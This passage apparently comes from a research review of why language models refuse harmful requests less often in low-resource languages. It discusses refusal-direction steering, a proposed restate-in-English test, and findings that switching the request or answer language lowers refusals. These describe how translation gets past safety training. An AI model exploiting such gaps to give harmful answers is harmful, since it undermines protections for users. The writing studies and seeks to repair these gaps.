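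Aziz and colleagues' repair is a better test because their models did have a large gap and they checked harmless requests. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, mostly with examples from high-resource languages. They set the classifier's threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier flagged a request as harmful, they added the harmfulness direction, and otherwise they removed it.

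Without the repair, refusal rates in the low-resource languages were about 34 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. With it, the difference was 54.5 points, and general exam accuracy stayed about the same. The classifier's only input is the model's own activity, so the model must have held information about harm that it did not use in deciding what to refuse. This is probably the best evidence for a separation between understanding and refusal in low-resource languages. Still, sorting requests into two groups takes much less information than fully understanding them, and a few recognisable words could supply much of it. The difference also remained well below that in high-resource languages, so the repair solved only part of the problem.

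*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* proposes fixing missed refusals by adding the English refusal direction to a model's activations as it answers in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala or Hausa. A test of this fix would also need harmless requests, since adding the direction can make a model refuse those too.

### Restating the request first

A simpler fix would be to have the model restate a difficult request in plain English before responding. If it restates the request correctly and then refuses, it had understood the request well enough from the start. If it cannot restate the request, it originally failed at least partly because it did not understand. If it restates the request correctly but still gives a harmful answer, neither poor comprehension nor the unusual form can fully explain the failure.

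Existing experiments come close to this but do not quite do it. Nawal and colleagues asked models to summarise harmful requests in English. The small open models got most summaries of requests in low-resource languages wrong, so restating the requests could do little for them. The larger models did much better, but they wrote the summaries in a separate test, so the results do not show whether a model that had just summarised a request would then refuse it. In Panda and Rai's experiment on tone, a second model neutralised the wording, so it is also unclear what the tested model had understood.

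Nawal and colleagues found that the four commercial models gave more harmful answers to English requests when they had to answer in the language of a translated web page. In 52% of the cases where an answer became harmful, the same model had refused when it had to answer in English. Some replies would probably change between any two runs, but refusals also fell overall, by 8 percentage points in Chinese and 10 in Hindi. Only the language of the answer had changed, so the models refused less often without understanding the requests any less.

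Translating a request into plain English makes it easier to process, but also puts it in the form that safety training covers best. If the model then starts refusing again, either change could be the reason. Researchers could separate the two by also having the model restate the request more simply in the original language. This should restore some refusals if difficulty is the cause, but do little without translation into English if safety training coverage is the cause.

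Prompting a model to use what it knows may also help less than hoped. Choi and Kwon told seven models to reassess which option was best given the new facts. With this instruction, every model kept to the harmful choice less often, but the average rate fell only from 25.0% to 19.9%.
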